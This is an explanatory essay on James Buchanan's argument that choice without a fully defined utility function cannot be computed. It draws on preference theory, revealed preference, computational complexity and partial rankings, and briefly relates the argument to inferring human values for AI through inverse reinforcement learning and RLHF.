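# Undefined preferences, mechanical choice and the inference of values from behaviour

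## Preferences, utility functions and choice

Economists and decision theorists describe what a person wants as a ranking of options. They often express the ranking as a utility function, which gives preferred options higher numbers. In 1964 the American economist James Buchanan argued that choosing with a fully defined utility function is computation, and that where the function is not defined, no computer can derive it, because it does not exist. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) who try to teach machines human values from records of human behaviour have since faced the same problem, because the people whose behaviour is recorded may not yet know what they want.

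### Two job offers

Suppose that someone has two job offers and cares about two things, pay and free time. On a scale from 0 to 10, job A scores 8 for pay and 3 for free time, while job B scores 4 for pay and 8 for free time. Suppose too that a job's worth to this person is a weighted sum:

worth = w × pay + (1 − w) × free time

Here w is a number between 0 and 1, the weight that the person puts on pay. With w = 0.6, job A scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0 and job B scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6, so A wins. The jobs tie when w is 5/9, or about 0.56; a higher weight favours A and a lower one favours B. Anyone who knows w could do this arithmetic for the person, so any difficulty in the decision lies in settling w. A friend who sees the person accept A can conclude that w is at least 5/9, provided that the person already had a settled w.

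Engineers build machines that select options in this way. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the planning software of self-driving cars, which scores candidate trajectories on safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency, combines the scores in a weighted sum and picks the trajectory with the best total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. Wang adds that nobody claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. If anyone made a decision, it was the engineers when they set the weights.

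### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

A preference compares two options from one person's point of view. The basic comparison is "at least as good as", written ≽. A ≽ B means that the person either prefers A to B or finds them equally good. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the person strictly prefers A; if both hold, the person is indifferent. Together, these comparisons make up the person's preference relation.

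The options must be fully described. Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, says he has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" as such, because which he prefers depends on the hour, the weather and what he is eating. He can, however, rank coffee with cereal at seven in the morning against beer with the same cereal. "Job A" must likewise stand for everything about taking job A that matters to the person, so the two scores for pay and free time are a simplification.

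Economists usually assume that a preference relation is complete and transitive. *Completeness* means that for any two options X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both, so the person has ranked every pair, if only as equal. *Transitivity* means that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries ought to prefer cherries to strawberries.

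The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector owns stamp A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She should be willing to pay ten cents to swap A for C, ten more to swap C for B, and another ten to swap B for A. She then owns the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can begin again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that the argument must assume that some fee is always small enough to make the next swap worth paying for, whatever swaps came before.

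A standard counterexample uses a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may well be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet much prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. These preferences violate transitivity without being obviously foolish, although a dealer could still exploit a drinker who agreed to swap neighbouring cups for nothing.

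Completeness has weaker support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether a person should be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements a person has but does not require a judgement about every pair of options. These gaps are of several kinds, which matter a good deal to Buchanan's argument.

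Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of options has a utility function, which gives each option X a number u(X) so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. The simplest way to find these numbers is to count how many options on the list each option is at least as good as, including itself. For example, suppose there is a third offer, job C, which scores 5 for both pay and free time and so has a worth of 5.0. With w = 0.6, the person prefers A to B and B to C, so counting gives u(A) = 3, u(B) = 2 and u(C) = 1.

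The recipe works for any finite list, for the following reasons:

- Suppose that X ≽ Y. By transitivity, X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as, so X's count is no smaller than Y's.
- Suppose that the person strictly prefers X to Y. Then X's count includes X itself and Y's count does not, so X's count is larger.
- Suppose, going the other way, that X's count is at least as large as Y's. Then the person cannot strictly prefer Y, and completeness leaves only X ≽ Y.

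Conversely, any preference that such a function represents must be complete and transitive, as *Existence of Richter-Peleg representation* (2025) notes. This is because any two numbers can be ordered, and the order of numbers never runs in a circle. For a finite list, then, saying that someone has a utility function amounts to saying that their ranking has no gaps or cycles.

When there are infinitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function that represents it. Hausman imagines Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to settle ties. If both qualities vary continuously, her ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function can represent it. Each level of fuel efficiency would need its own interval on the number line, and the line cannot hold that many separate intervals. The problem does not arise when the options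 are finite, as in a choice between job offers.

The numbers show only how the options are ranked. The counts 3, 2 and 1 represent the three jobs as well as 6.0, 5.6 and 5.0 do, and so would 100, 7 and −2. If all we have is the ranking, it is meaningless to say that A beats B by 0.4. Hausman compares assigning utilities to writing options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row, and then numbering the rows from the bottom up. A utility is a row number, not an amount of pleasure, and nobody takes job A in order to obtain some utility.

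John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended this to gambles in 1944. They showed that if a person's preferences over gambles are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions on the treatment of probabilities, then numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the person's ranking of gambles matches the gambles' expected utilities, which are the averages of those numbers weighted by probability. The gaps between the numbers then have meaning. *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who is indifferent between a guaranteed holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The number for Bangkok must then be three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

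### What a utility function describes

This mathematics does not determine what the numbers represent. The word "choice" can mean deliberating or the action that ends the deliberation, and Hausman observes that economists mean the action. Their standard model takes preferences as "given", that is, known and fixed before the person chooses, and largely leaves deliberation out. Hausman treats this as a limit on what the model covers. It does not describe how someone works out what to prefer, but that does not make it irrational to do so.

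A utility function in the model can be understood in two quite different ways. Both date from the 1930s, when economists were trying to get away from the older idea of utility as a quantity of pleasure. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen dropped the quantities but still treated preferences as facts about the mind. Their main tool was the indifference curve, a line through all the combinations of two goods that a person finds equally good. Its slope shows how much of one good the person would give up for a little more of the other. For the job-seeker with w = 0.6, one more point of free time is worth two thirds of a point of pay, however much of each the person already has. Hicks and Allen assumed, more realistically, that people give up less and less pay for each further point of free time. On this *mental reading*, the rate of exchange is a fact about the person's mind before any contract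 is offered, and together with the available offers it causes the person to sign one contract rather than the other.

Hicks and Allen did not quite commit themselves to the view that indifference curves exist before the moment of choice. Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, concludes only that their theory allows for this view, but he thinks many later economists write as if they believed it.

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to start again without mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and working from choices alone. If a person takes job A when B is also on offer, the choice reveals that the person finds A at least as good as B. Samuelson's approach requires only consistency. Someone who takes A when B is available must never take B and turn down A from any list that contains both. When a person's choices from every possible short list meet this condition,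 economists can use them to construct a complete and transitive relation whose top-ranked options on each list are the ones the person chose. The counting recipe then turns the relation into a utility function.

On this *summary reading*, the utility function records a person's choices compactly but does not explain them. Saying that the person took A because A had the highest utility only repeats that the person took A. In his lecture for the 1970 Nobel prize in economics, Samuelson compared this kind of description with the physicist's remark that Galileo's ball rolls down an inclined plane as if to minimise a certain integral. The remark helps physicists predict the ball's path, but nobody takes it to mean that the ball is trying to minimise anything.

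The summary reading faces serious objections as an account of what preferences are. Hausman cites Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He could still have eloped with her, so by the definition he preferred death to eloping. But he didn't prefer death; he had a false belief about what was possible. Hausman also notes that people have preferences about matters on which they will never get to choose, and that defining these by what a person *would* choose brings back something unobservable, which Samuelson set out to avoid. Rizzo adds that if no preferences exist before the choices, it is hard to see why the choices should be consistent with one another. The summary is still usable for prediction as long as people keep choosing as they have, but these objections make it hard to believe that a preference is only a pattern of choices.

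Scholars disagree about which reading economists now hold. Rizzo calls the dominant view essentially Samuelson's, and quotes a textbook that treats the utility function as a convenient summary device. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences, revised in 2022, reports that economists have largely not followed Samuelson and that the psychological reading appears to dominate. Both are probably partly right, because textbook definitions tend to follow Samuelson, while economists' explanations of actual events rely on what people believe and want. Rizzo also describes the literature on choice as a messy mixture of the two approaches.

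Completeness is almost guaranteed on the summary reading, because a person faced with two options always does something, even if that is walking away, and whatever the person does counts as a preference. On the mental reading, completeness is a substantial claim about someone's state of mind that may well be false. The person with two job offers may accept A because the deadline has arrived, without ever ranking A against B.

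Whether a utility function is "fully defined" before a choice also depends on what "utility function" means. If it means a mental state, some people may have a complete one in advance and others may not, and the question is worth asking case by case. If it means only a summary of choices already made, it never covers the next choice until the person has made it, however certain or torn the person is. An argument that switches between these meanings can make a trivial point look like a discovery about human freedom.

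Two methods that AI researchers use to learn what people want have the same ambiguity. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers specify a numerical reward, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm takes a record of what a person or other agent did and infers the reward function that the agent seems to have been pursuing. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots among other systems, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and the developers use those judgements to train the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF both start from behaviour, as Samuelson did, but the people who use them usually hope to find what Hicks and Allen kept, a set of wants that already existed before anyone looked for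 it.

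## Buchanan's argument about choice and computation

Buchanan made his argument in "What Should Economists Do?", a 1964 article on the proper subject of economics. Most economists then accepted the British economist Lionel Robbins's 1932 definition, which Fraser Institute's *What Should Economists Do—and Not Do?* quotes. According to Robbins, economics studies how people behave when they have several ends and scarce means that could serve any of them. Someone with twenty free hours a week and three uses for them has an economic problem, and the solution is the division of hours that serves the three ends best. Finding that division requires a common scale for the ends. Buchanan later recalled, in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) reproduces, that economists supplied such a scale and called it "utility" or "value".

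Buchanan named Robbins as his adversary and raised two objections to Robbins's definition of economics. The first was that it tempts economists to move from asking how a person should use her resources to asking how society should use its own, although a society has no mind with which to rank anything. The second was that allocation leaves the individual nothing to decide. Once someone has specified the ends, the means and the scale, only "applied mathematics" or managerial science remains. Sugden, in *What should economists do now?*, takes Buchanan to be objecting to models of maximisation as a guide to what markets are, and not to all use of them. Buchanan seems to have thought them useful for prediction.

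### Three claims

The six-sentence passage on choice is on page 217 of the article, and The Dangerous Economist's *James Buchanan, Frank Knight and John Stuart Mill on choice and utility* (2022) reprints it in full. Buchanan begins by saying that the theory of choice "presents a paradox". If the chooser's utility function is fully defined in advance, choice is "purely mechanical" and involves no weighing of alternatives. If it is not, choice becomes real and decisions become "unpredictable mental events". He then restates this in the first person, saying that a computer can make all his choices if he knows what he wants, but that if he does not, "no possible computer can derive my utility function since it does not really exist".

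There are three claims here:

1. If a person's utility function is fully defined before the choice, the choice is mechanical: a fixed procedure can work it out from the options and what is already true of the chooser.
2. If the function is not fully defined, the choice is real and nobody can predict it.
3. If the function is not fully defined, no computer can derive it, because there is nothing to derive.

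Claim 1 does not imply claim 2, since a job-seeker with no settled ranking may still follow the rule of taking the first offer that arrives, and anyone who knows the rule can predict her choice. Claim 3 does not depend on claim 2 either. A neuroscientist might one day predict from a brain scan that she will take job A, without finding any ranking that puts A above B.

Claim 3 also moves quickly from a function that is "not wholly defined" to one that "does not really exist". This is mathematically sound in the strict sense, since no utility function exactly represents a ranking with even one unranked pair. But much about a person's preferences may still be defined. Suppose the job-seeker is sure that her weight on pay lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7 and has settled nothing further. Job A then scores between 5.5 and 6.5, job B between 5.2 and 6.0, and job C exactly 5.0. Whether A beats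 B depends on where in the range the weight ends up, but both beat C at every weight in the range. A very simple program could therefore work out that she should turn down C, even though no computer can derive her utility function.

### Not knowing and not having

"I do not know what I want" can describe several situations. The job-seeker may not know enough about the jobs, for example whether she could stand the manager who comes with job A. Uncertainty of this kind is compatible with a fully defined utility function, though commentators often use it to illustrate Buchanan's point. The Fraser Institute's chapter contrasts his view with the case of someone who is certain that a peach will satisfy her more than a pear, and a 2020 Econlib post on Buchanan mentions a diner who cannot be sure that the steak will be better than the salmon. If the diner has a settled value for each way the meal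 could turn out, and a probability for each, a computer can calculate the expected utilities and order for her.

She may instead have a preference that she has never noticed. Suppose that for years she has accepted overtime whenever it paid above a certain rate and refused it otherwise, without ever putting the rate into words. If asked how much pay an evening is worth to her, she wouldn't know. A program could make a decent estimate from her payslips and the offers she refused, because she already has a preference to derive.

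Or she may have no rate of exchange between pay and free time, because she has never had to give up one for the other and has not yet thought about it. In that case, there is no answer to find in her records or in her mind. Of these situations, this is the only one to which claim 3 applies.

Buchanan's last sentence moves from a person who does not *know* what he wants to a function that does not *exist*. That step is valid only if people know all their wants. The woman with the payslips does not, and Buchanan gives no argument for the assumption in the passage. His preceding sentences, about whether a function is defined, suggest that he used "know" loosely, so a charitable reader can take him to mean that the wants do not exist. Read the same way, his sentence about knowing what one wants makes a stronger claim, that if a person's wants are settled, a computer with the right information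 could choose for her even if she cannot say what they are.

### Crusoe, Friday and Kirzner's objection

Buchanan used Robinson Crusoe to illustrate the difference between computing and the behaviour that economists should study, as Alain Marciano describes in his review of Buchanan's essays for Econlib. Alone on the island, Crusoe has a computational problem because he has to get the most out of his time and materials. When Friday arrives, Crusoe may treat him as one more feature of the island to use for his own ends. The problem then remains computational, even if goods change hands. But if the two look for terms that both can accept, they begin "a wholly different, and wholly new, sort of behaviour", namely exchange. Buchanan had a similar complaint about the textbook model of perfect competition, in which, as Sugden explains, each person takes prices as given and solves a private maximisation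 problem without dealing directly with anybody.

The Crusoe example distinguishes cases by whether someone is dealing with another person, while the passage about utility functions distinguishes them by whether the person's preferences are settled. These are separate questions. Crusoe alone may be torn between building a boat and making a home on the island, and two merchants who have traded the same goods for twenty years may each know exactly what they would accept. The example therefore supports Buchanan's view of what economists should study but does little to support the three claims.

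Israel Kirzner, an economist who had written his dissertation under Ludwig von Mises, criticized the separation of exchange from choice in a comment he sent Buchanan in March 1964 and published in 1965. Kirzner argued that people look for others to trade with because they want to avoid wasting what they have, so exchange fits within Robbins's definition "without strain". He concluded that Buchanan had left out people's plans by putting exchange first, and that economists should instead start from individuals who plan and choose, and explain exchange as a consequence.

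Buchanan replied on 25 March 1964 with a section that he had cut from the article to save space. He granted that Mises, Friedrich Hayek and Kirzner had improved on Robbins, but he thought that a discipline defined by choice would have no boundary, since people choose in every part of life. He would concentrate on "individual choice behavior that involves conscious cooperation among individuals". That focus gives economics a boundary but does not explain how people could trade without wanting some things more than others, and Kirzner seems to have been right about that. Still, Kirzner's objection does not refute claim 3. To swap fish for coconuts, Friday has to prefer the coconuts by the time he hands over the fish, but he need not have ranked every pair of things on the island.

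### Cost in the mind of the chooser

In *Cost and Choice* (1969), Buchanan approached choice through cost. The preface begins with the cost of reading it, which is the value the reader places, when she chooses to read, on the best other use of her time. This value remains a guess, because once she has chosen to read she can never find out what the alternative would have been like.

Buchanan's main complaint in *Cost and Choice* is that economists confuse a theory that predicts behaviour with a theory of choice. His example of a predictive theory comes from Adam Smith. If hunters need one day to kill a deer and two days to kill a beaver, a beaver should exchange for two deer, and an observer can work this out without asking what the hunters are thinking. In such a theory, Buchanan writes, "Individuals do not choose; they behave predictably". If the price never settles at two deer, an economist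 can say that hunters must care about something besides labour and add it to their utility functions. But the revised theory is compatible with any price, so it no longer predicts anything.

In a theory of choice, by contrast, cost is what the chooser expects to lose by giving up the best alternative, and it exists only in the chooser's mind. Buchanan concludes that nobody else can measure it, because people can't directly observe each other's experience. This is a weaker point than claim 3. He writes that cost exists as a subjective experience before the choice and vanishes afterwards, so there is something to find before the choice, even if it is hard to observe. The book therefore gives much more reason to think that preferences are hidden from outsiders than to think that they are missing.

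### Choosing whom to become

Buchanan came closer to such a reason in "Natural and Artifactual Man" (1979). "Natural man" responds to stimuli much as Buchanan's dog does, and his genes and surroundings explain what he does. "Artifactual man" makes himself through his choices. Sugden reports Buchanan's examples of education and music. Someone who studies and practises may come to appreciate music that she did not care for before. She spends time and money to become a person with different tastes, who will "embody a different 'utility function'", as Buchanan put it in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Becoming*. From such cases he moved to a "more radical notion", that individuals have no well-defined objectives "that exist independently of choices themselves".

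Changing tastes do not establish that notion. A person whose utility function will change by next year still has one now, and the music student could in principle have a complete ranking today of all the people she might become. Buchanan needs the further premise that she cannot rank them yet, perhaps because she has no idea what it would be like to be some of them. His wording does not make clear whether she has a ranking but does not know it, or has no complete ranking yet. Buchanan writes that a person wants liberty because he "does not know what man he will want to become", and "know" is ambiguous here in the same way as in 1964.

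The essay is also more cautious about prediction than the article was. Cato Institute's *What Should Economists Do* quotes Buchanan saying that predictions about people must always be "less accurate" than predictions about animals. It adds that forecasts can be good for large numbers of people even if they are unreliable for one individual. Claim 2 would need individual decisions to be unpredictable, which is a much stronger condition than being harder to predict than animals' behaviour.

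Buchanan said he was reading the British economist G. L. S. Shackle when he wrote the essay. He credited Shackle with the point that the ideal of rationality eliminates choice, and borrowed his word "choosables" for the alternatives open to a person. He had already included an appendix on Shackle's account of decision in *Cost and Choice*.

The debt to Frank Knight, who taught Buchanan at the University of Chicago, goes back further but is harder to pin down. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with James Buchanan* (1995), Buchanan credited Knight with teaching him to challenge everything, which is an attitude more than a doctrine. Lewis and Dold (2019) argue in *James Buchanan on the Nature of Choice* that both Knight and Shackle shaped his view that people can select their own preferences. Knight had written in 1935 that life is "an exploration in the field of values" and that people strive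 "to find our real wants". This clearly resembles Buchanan's view, but explorers find things that already exist, so Knight's words fit hidden preferences at least as well as preferences that don't yet exist. Knight came closer to the idea of self-creation in a remark that Buchanan quotes in the 1979 essay, which says that people acquire good character chiefly by pretending to be better than they are until part of the pretence becomes a habit.

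### The omniscient designer

Buchanan's shortest version of the argument, "Order Defined in the Process of Its Emergence" (1982), fills a single page. The political theorist Norman Barry had written that the order of a market can look like the product of an omniscient mind. Economists usually explain the comparison by supposing that a designer who knew everyone's utility function and constraints could calculate the outcome of all the trading and bring it about by decree. Buchanan denies that these utility functions exist before people choose. An economist can afterwards write down functions that people behaved "as if" they were maximising, but the choosing itself generated those functions. Buchanan argues that people do not know what they will choose until they enter the market, so an omniscient designer cannot know either, "unless, of course, we are to preclude individual freedom of will".

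Without the last clause the inference fails. A waiter may know what a regular customer will order before she opens the menu, so a person's not knowing her own next choice does not show that nobody else could know it. Adding free will makes the inference work if it means that nothing true beforehand settles what a person will do. But then the state of her utility function hardly matters, because even with a complete ranking she would be free to act against it, and her choice would not be mechanical, contrary to claim 1. If something true beforehand does settle her choice, an omniscient designer could foresee it from the state of her brain and surroundings, whether or not she has a utility function. The argument had therefore changed by 1982 from one that depended on whether a person's preferences were settled, as it did in 1964, to one that depended on a contested doctrine about free will.

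Russo (2023), in *The God of the Market*, challenges that doctrine with an idea from Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit. Molina held that God knows what could happen, what does happen and also what each person *would* freely do in any circumstances. God could then know what everyone in a world would choose before deciding to create it, and their choices would be no less free. Russo grants that no government has knowledge like this, so the case against central planning can survive in a more modest form. Molina's view is disputed, and in 1607 the Catholic Church declined to decide between it and a rival Dominican account. Molina's view also assumes that there are truths about what a person would choose before she has chosen, which is close to what Buchanan denies. Russo's challenge shows that one subordinate clause in Buchanan's argument depends on large theological or metaphysical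 assumptions, more than it refutes him.

### Rizzo's reading

Rizzo defends a version of Buchanan's view based on how people experience choosing over time. He distinguishes it from two other views that deny preferences exist before a choice. Samuelson's followers leave the chooser's mind out altogether. Researchers who study constructed preferences hold that people form a preference when they are asked a question, and that the way of asking controls the answer. Rizzo's chooser has a mind, can reject how others frame a question, and forms a preference gradually, so that the choice is "only the final phase in preference creation". His example is people deciding on medical treatment or writing a living will, who often have no existing preference to consult. He argues that their consent still matters because giving it is part of working out what they value.

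This reading keeps claim 3 from being trivial. Sugden quotes a later essay (1991) in which Buchanan writes that "All there is are individual choices". Taken literally, this is the summary reading of a utility function, and it makes claim 3 true of every choice not yet made, even when a man is about to order the same coffee for the thousandth time. Rizzo's version concerns what is in a person's mind before she chooses, so it can be true of some decisions and false of others.

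Gradual formation also limits the claim, because if a preference forms gradually, some of it exists before the person decides. An observer who asks late in the process may find nearly all of it. Rizzo himself allows that economists may reasonably assume pre-existing preferences when they study repetitive or familiar choices.

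## Whether mechanical choice needs a complete utility function

According to claim 1, a fully defined utility function is enough to make a choice mechanical. Buchanan seems to have believed the converse too, since he treated every choice without such a function as real and unpredictable. Claim 1 needs some corrections, most of them small, to be true. The job offers are enough to show that the converse is false.

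### What a utility function leaves out

A utility function determines a choice only from a given list of options, or *menu*, and people may be wrong about their own menus. *The complexity of the consumer problem* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler 2021) describes John, who spends a little over $3 every morning on a latte and a newspaper. He dislikes public transport but thinks he cannot afford a car. His friend Mary points out that if he gave up the latte and newspaper, he could pay the $99 a month that a small car costs. John buys the car, although he already knew all the prices and his tastes have not changed. A computer using John's utility function and the menu as he first saw it would have kept choosing the latte and newspaper.

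The menu must also specify how each option comes about. Sen (1997) notes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. A guest may be glad if the host gives her the last slice of cake but refuse to take it herself.

The choice also depends on the job-seeker's beliefs. Suppose job A is worth 6.0 to her if she gets on with the manager and 4.0 if she does not, while job B is worth 5.6 either way. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that they will get on, job A has an expected worth of 0.9 × 6.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 5.8, which is higher than B's. If she puts the chance at 50%, job A's expected worth is 5.0, which is lower than B's. The two jobs have the same expected worth when she puts the chance at 80%.

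She also needs a rule for turning these numbers into a decision. Averaging is one rule, but it makes sense only if the numbers are the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern constructed. A very cautious person might instead compare the worst outcomes, 4.0 and 5.6, and choose B whatever she thinks of the manager.

Sugden quotes Buchanan's 1979 statement that "Choice requires the presence of uncertainty for its very meaning". But uncertainty about the manager only adds inputs to the calculation. Buchanan may have meant the deeper uncertainty that interested Shackle, in which a person cannot even list what might happen. Someone in that position could hardly have a complete ranking of the outcomes, so her case is not relevant to claim 1.

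At w = 5/9 the jobs tie at about 5.8, and either choice is consistent with the utility function. If the job-seeker always takes the earlier offer, an observer who knows of the habit can predict what she will do. If she tosses a coin, this is strictly speaking a counterexample to claim 1, because her wants are settled but no procedure can work out her choice from them.

These objections do little to weaken Buchanan's claim. He could reply that someone who knows what he wants has settled beliefs, a settled attitude to risk and some habit for breaking ties, and that a computer choosing for him would also need to know the available options. The amended claim is plausible, but fewer people will satisfy its condition, since hardly anyone has a probability for everything that could go wrong in a new job.

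### Sixty goods and a budget

A computer with all this information still has to find the best option. Suppose a shopper is deciding which of 60 goods to buy, with at most one of each. There are 2⁶⁰ bundles, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion bundles a second would take more than 36 years to check them all, and each additional good would double the time.

A large number of bundles does not by itself make the problem hard, as Gilboa and colleagues point out. Suppose that each good has a price and a fixed worth to the shopper, and that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods. Finding the most valuable bundle that she can afford is then the *knapsack problem*, which takes its name from a hiker deciding what to pack under a weight limit. If the prices are in whole pounds and the budget is £1,000, a program can solve it with a table:

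1. For every budget from £0 to £1,000, it works out the best purchase using only the first good.
2. It does the same using the first two goods, then the first three, and so on up to 60.
3. Each new entry takes one comparison, between leaving the new good out and buying it along with the best use of the remaining money, which is already in the table.

This takes about 60,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The shortcut stops working if the budget has 18 digits, because the table is then as unmanageable as the list of bundles. It also generally fails if the goods are worth more or less in combination than separately.

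Gilboa and colleagues study goods that matter in combination. In their example, a shopper wants electronic devices that between them can make calls, send texts and emails, play music, browse the internet and store photos. Her utility is 1 if her devices cover all these features and 0 otherwise. A second version uses a utility function that meets the usual textbook assumptions. It counts how many of her devices have each feature and multiplies the counts together. If two of her devices store photos but none plays music, the product is 0. It reaches 1 only when she has every feature.

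If every device costs £1 and the shopper has £5, asking whether she can reach a utility of 1 is the same as asking whether some five devices together cover all the features. This is the set cover problem, which is *NP-complete*. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method of finding one stays fast as the problem grows. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so many actual shopping problems may still be easy.

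The answer also depends on the form of the utility function. If someone supplies a table with the utility of every bundle, a program only has to read down the table and remember the best entry. For 60 goods, though, the table has 2⁶⁰ rows. Gilboa and colleagues think it more plausible that people have something like a formula, which lets them work out the utility of any bundle that comes to mind. A formula fixes the utility of every bundle, but finding the best bundle may still take longer than a lifetime. "Fully defined" could therefore mean that every utility is already listed or only that each one can be worked out, an ambiguity that Buchanan does not seem to have considered.

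This bears on his remark that a computer could make all his choices if he knew what he wanted. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a shopper who knows her utility function exactly and hands her future purchases to a program. This prevents mistakes caused by forgetfulness or temptation, but she cannot count on the program to solve problems as hard as these, so she may have to give it rules of thumb.

The choice is still mechanical, however long it takes, because checking every bundle in turn is a fixed procedure that requires no judgement and ends after a finite number of steps. But the shopper may never find the best bundle, so what she buys may no longer reflect her utility function.

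### How people search

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems on a computer. Each person had two four-minute attempts at each problem and earned more the closer the total value came to the maximum. The participants found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, but on average their sets were worth 97.4% of the maximum, compared with an expected 85.3% for knapsacks filled at random. The success rate on individual problems ranged from about 3% to 74%.

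Many participants seem to have started with the *greedy* rule, taking the items with the most value per unit of weight first. For example, suppose a shopper has £10. A lamp costs £6 and is worth 60 points to her, while a rug and a mirror cost £5 each and are worth 45 points each. She follows the greedy rule and takes the lamp, because it gives her 10 points per £1 and the others give 9, and then she cannot afford anything else. Her choice is entirely mechanical, but it does not maximise her utility, because the rug and the mirror together would have been worth 90 points.

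Murawski and Bossaerts measured the difficulty of a problem by how many items a person must pick by trial and error before the greedy rule will complete the best set. In the shopping example the number is one, because a shopper who starts with the rug will then add the mirror. Participants succeeded less often as this number rose. Later studies, summarised in Murawski's overview of his research, found that mathematical properties of a knapsack problem predict both how long people spend on it and how likely they are to solve it. An observer may therefore need to know how a person searches, as well as what she wants, to predict a difficult choice.

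Murawski and Bossaerts conclude, more strongly, that if an optimisation problem is intractable, the preferences behind it are "effectively incomplete". This seems wrong about their own experiment. Participants earned more for a higher total, and the screen showed the total for whatever they had selected, so they could rank any two sets at a glance and their ranking had no gaps. Their difficulty was finding the best set. There were on average 1,381 ways to fill the knapsack, and participants tried about 14 sets per attempt.

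The conclusion has more force when comparing even two options takes a long search. Suppose the shopper has to choose between £500 vouchers for two different department stores. To learn which is worth more to her, she would have to find the best bundle in each store. Her utility function for goods implies an answer, but perhaps nobody will ever work it out. That looks more like a hidden preference than an incomplete one, at least if a ranking that follows from a person's wants counts as hers before anyone has derived it.

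Computational difficulty matters much less on the summary reading of utility. *Complexity and economics* (2011) responds to the hardness results in this way, proving that if a consumer's behaviour fits the maximisation of any utility function, it also fits the maximisation of one that is easy to maximise for every budget. An economist who only wants to describe purchases can therefore use the easy function. It does not follow that the shopper has that function in mind, and claim 1 is about what is already true of her.

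### Choices that no algorithm can compute

Some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, however long it runs. In the 1980s Alain Lewis asked whether algorithms could carry out the choices that economic theory attributes to rational people, and found cases in which they could not. K. Vela Velupillai later pursued similar questions under the name "computable economics".

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a collector prefers any program that eventually stops to £10, prefers £10 to any program that runs for ever, and does not otherwise care about programs. Her ranking is complete and transitive, and a utility function can represent it by assigning 2 to programs that stop, 1 to £10 and 0 to programs that run for ever. But an algorithm that always chose correctly for her between a program and £10 could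 be used to tell which programs stop, so no such algorithm exists.

Taken literally, claim 1 is false of the collector. Her utility function is fully defined, but no fixed procedure can work out the best choice from every menu she might face. The shopper, by contrast, has a procedure, but it takes too long.

The collector's case probably matters little for human choice. It requires infinitely many possible options, because for any finite list some table contains the right answers, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. Her wants are also simple, and she lacks only a fact about the program. In practice she would guess, and someone who knew her beliefs and her attitude to risk could predict the guess.

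### Choosing with part of a ranking

The converse of claim 1 is that a choice can be mechanical *only* if the utility function is fully defined. Suppose all anyone can say about the job-seeker's weight on pay is that it lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The three jobs then score as follows.

| Weight on pay (w) | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
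| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Job B comes first at every weight in the range, because A overtakes it only above 5/9. A program could therefore choose B for her without any more information. But jobs A and C change places at a weight of 0.4. If nothing about the job-seeker settles where in the range her weight lies, she has not ranked A against C, and no utility function represents her preferences. The choice among the three jobs is still mechanical. If B's employer withdraws the offer, the choice between A and C is mechanical only if she has some further rule for making it.

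To establish that one job is ahead of another for every permitted weight, the program only has to check the two ends of the range. The lead changes in a straight line as w changes, so a job that is ahead at both ends is ahead everywhere in between. With more than two considerations and linear limits on the weights, the smallest lead is always at a corner of the permitted region, and standard software can find it quickly. The arithmetic is the same whether the job-seeker has an exact weight that the observer does not know or has no exact weight.

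For such cases, Sen distinguishes between optimal and maximal options. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and *maximal* if the person prefers no other option to it. When the ranking is complete, the two coincide, because if she does not prefer Y to X, then X must be at least as good as Y. When the ranking has gaps, a menu may have several maximal options and no optimal one. If the job-seeker's weight is no more definite than "between 0.5 and 0.7", jobs A and B are both maximal but not optimal, and C is neither.

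A finite menu always has a maximal option as long as the person's strict preferences do not run in a circle. A search that starts at any option and keeps moving to one she prefers can never return to an option it has left, so it must end, and it ends at a maximal option. If her strict preferences are transitive and the menu has only one maximal option, she prefers it to everything else on the menu, so the choice is settled. If there are several maximal options, she needs a rule for picking among them.

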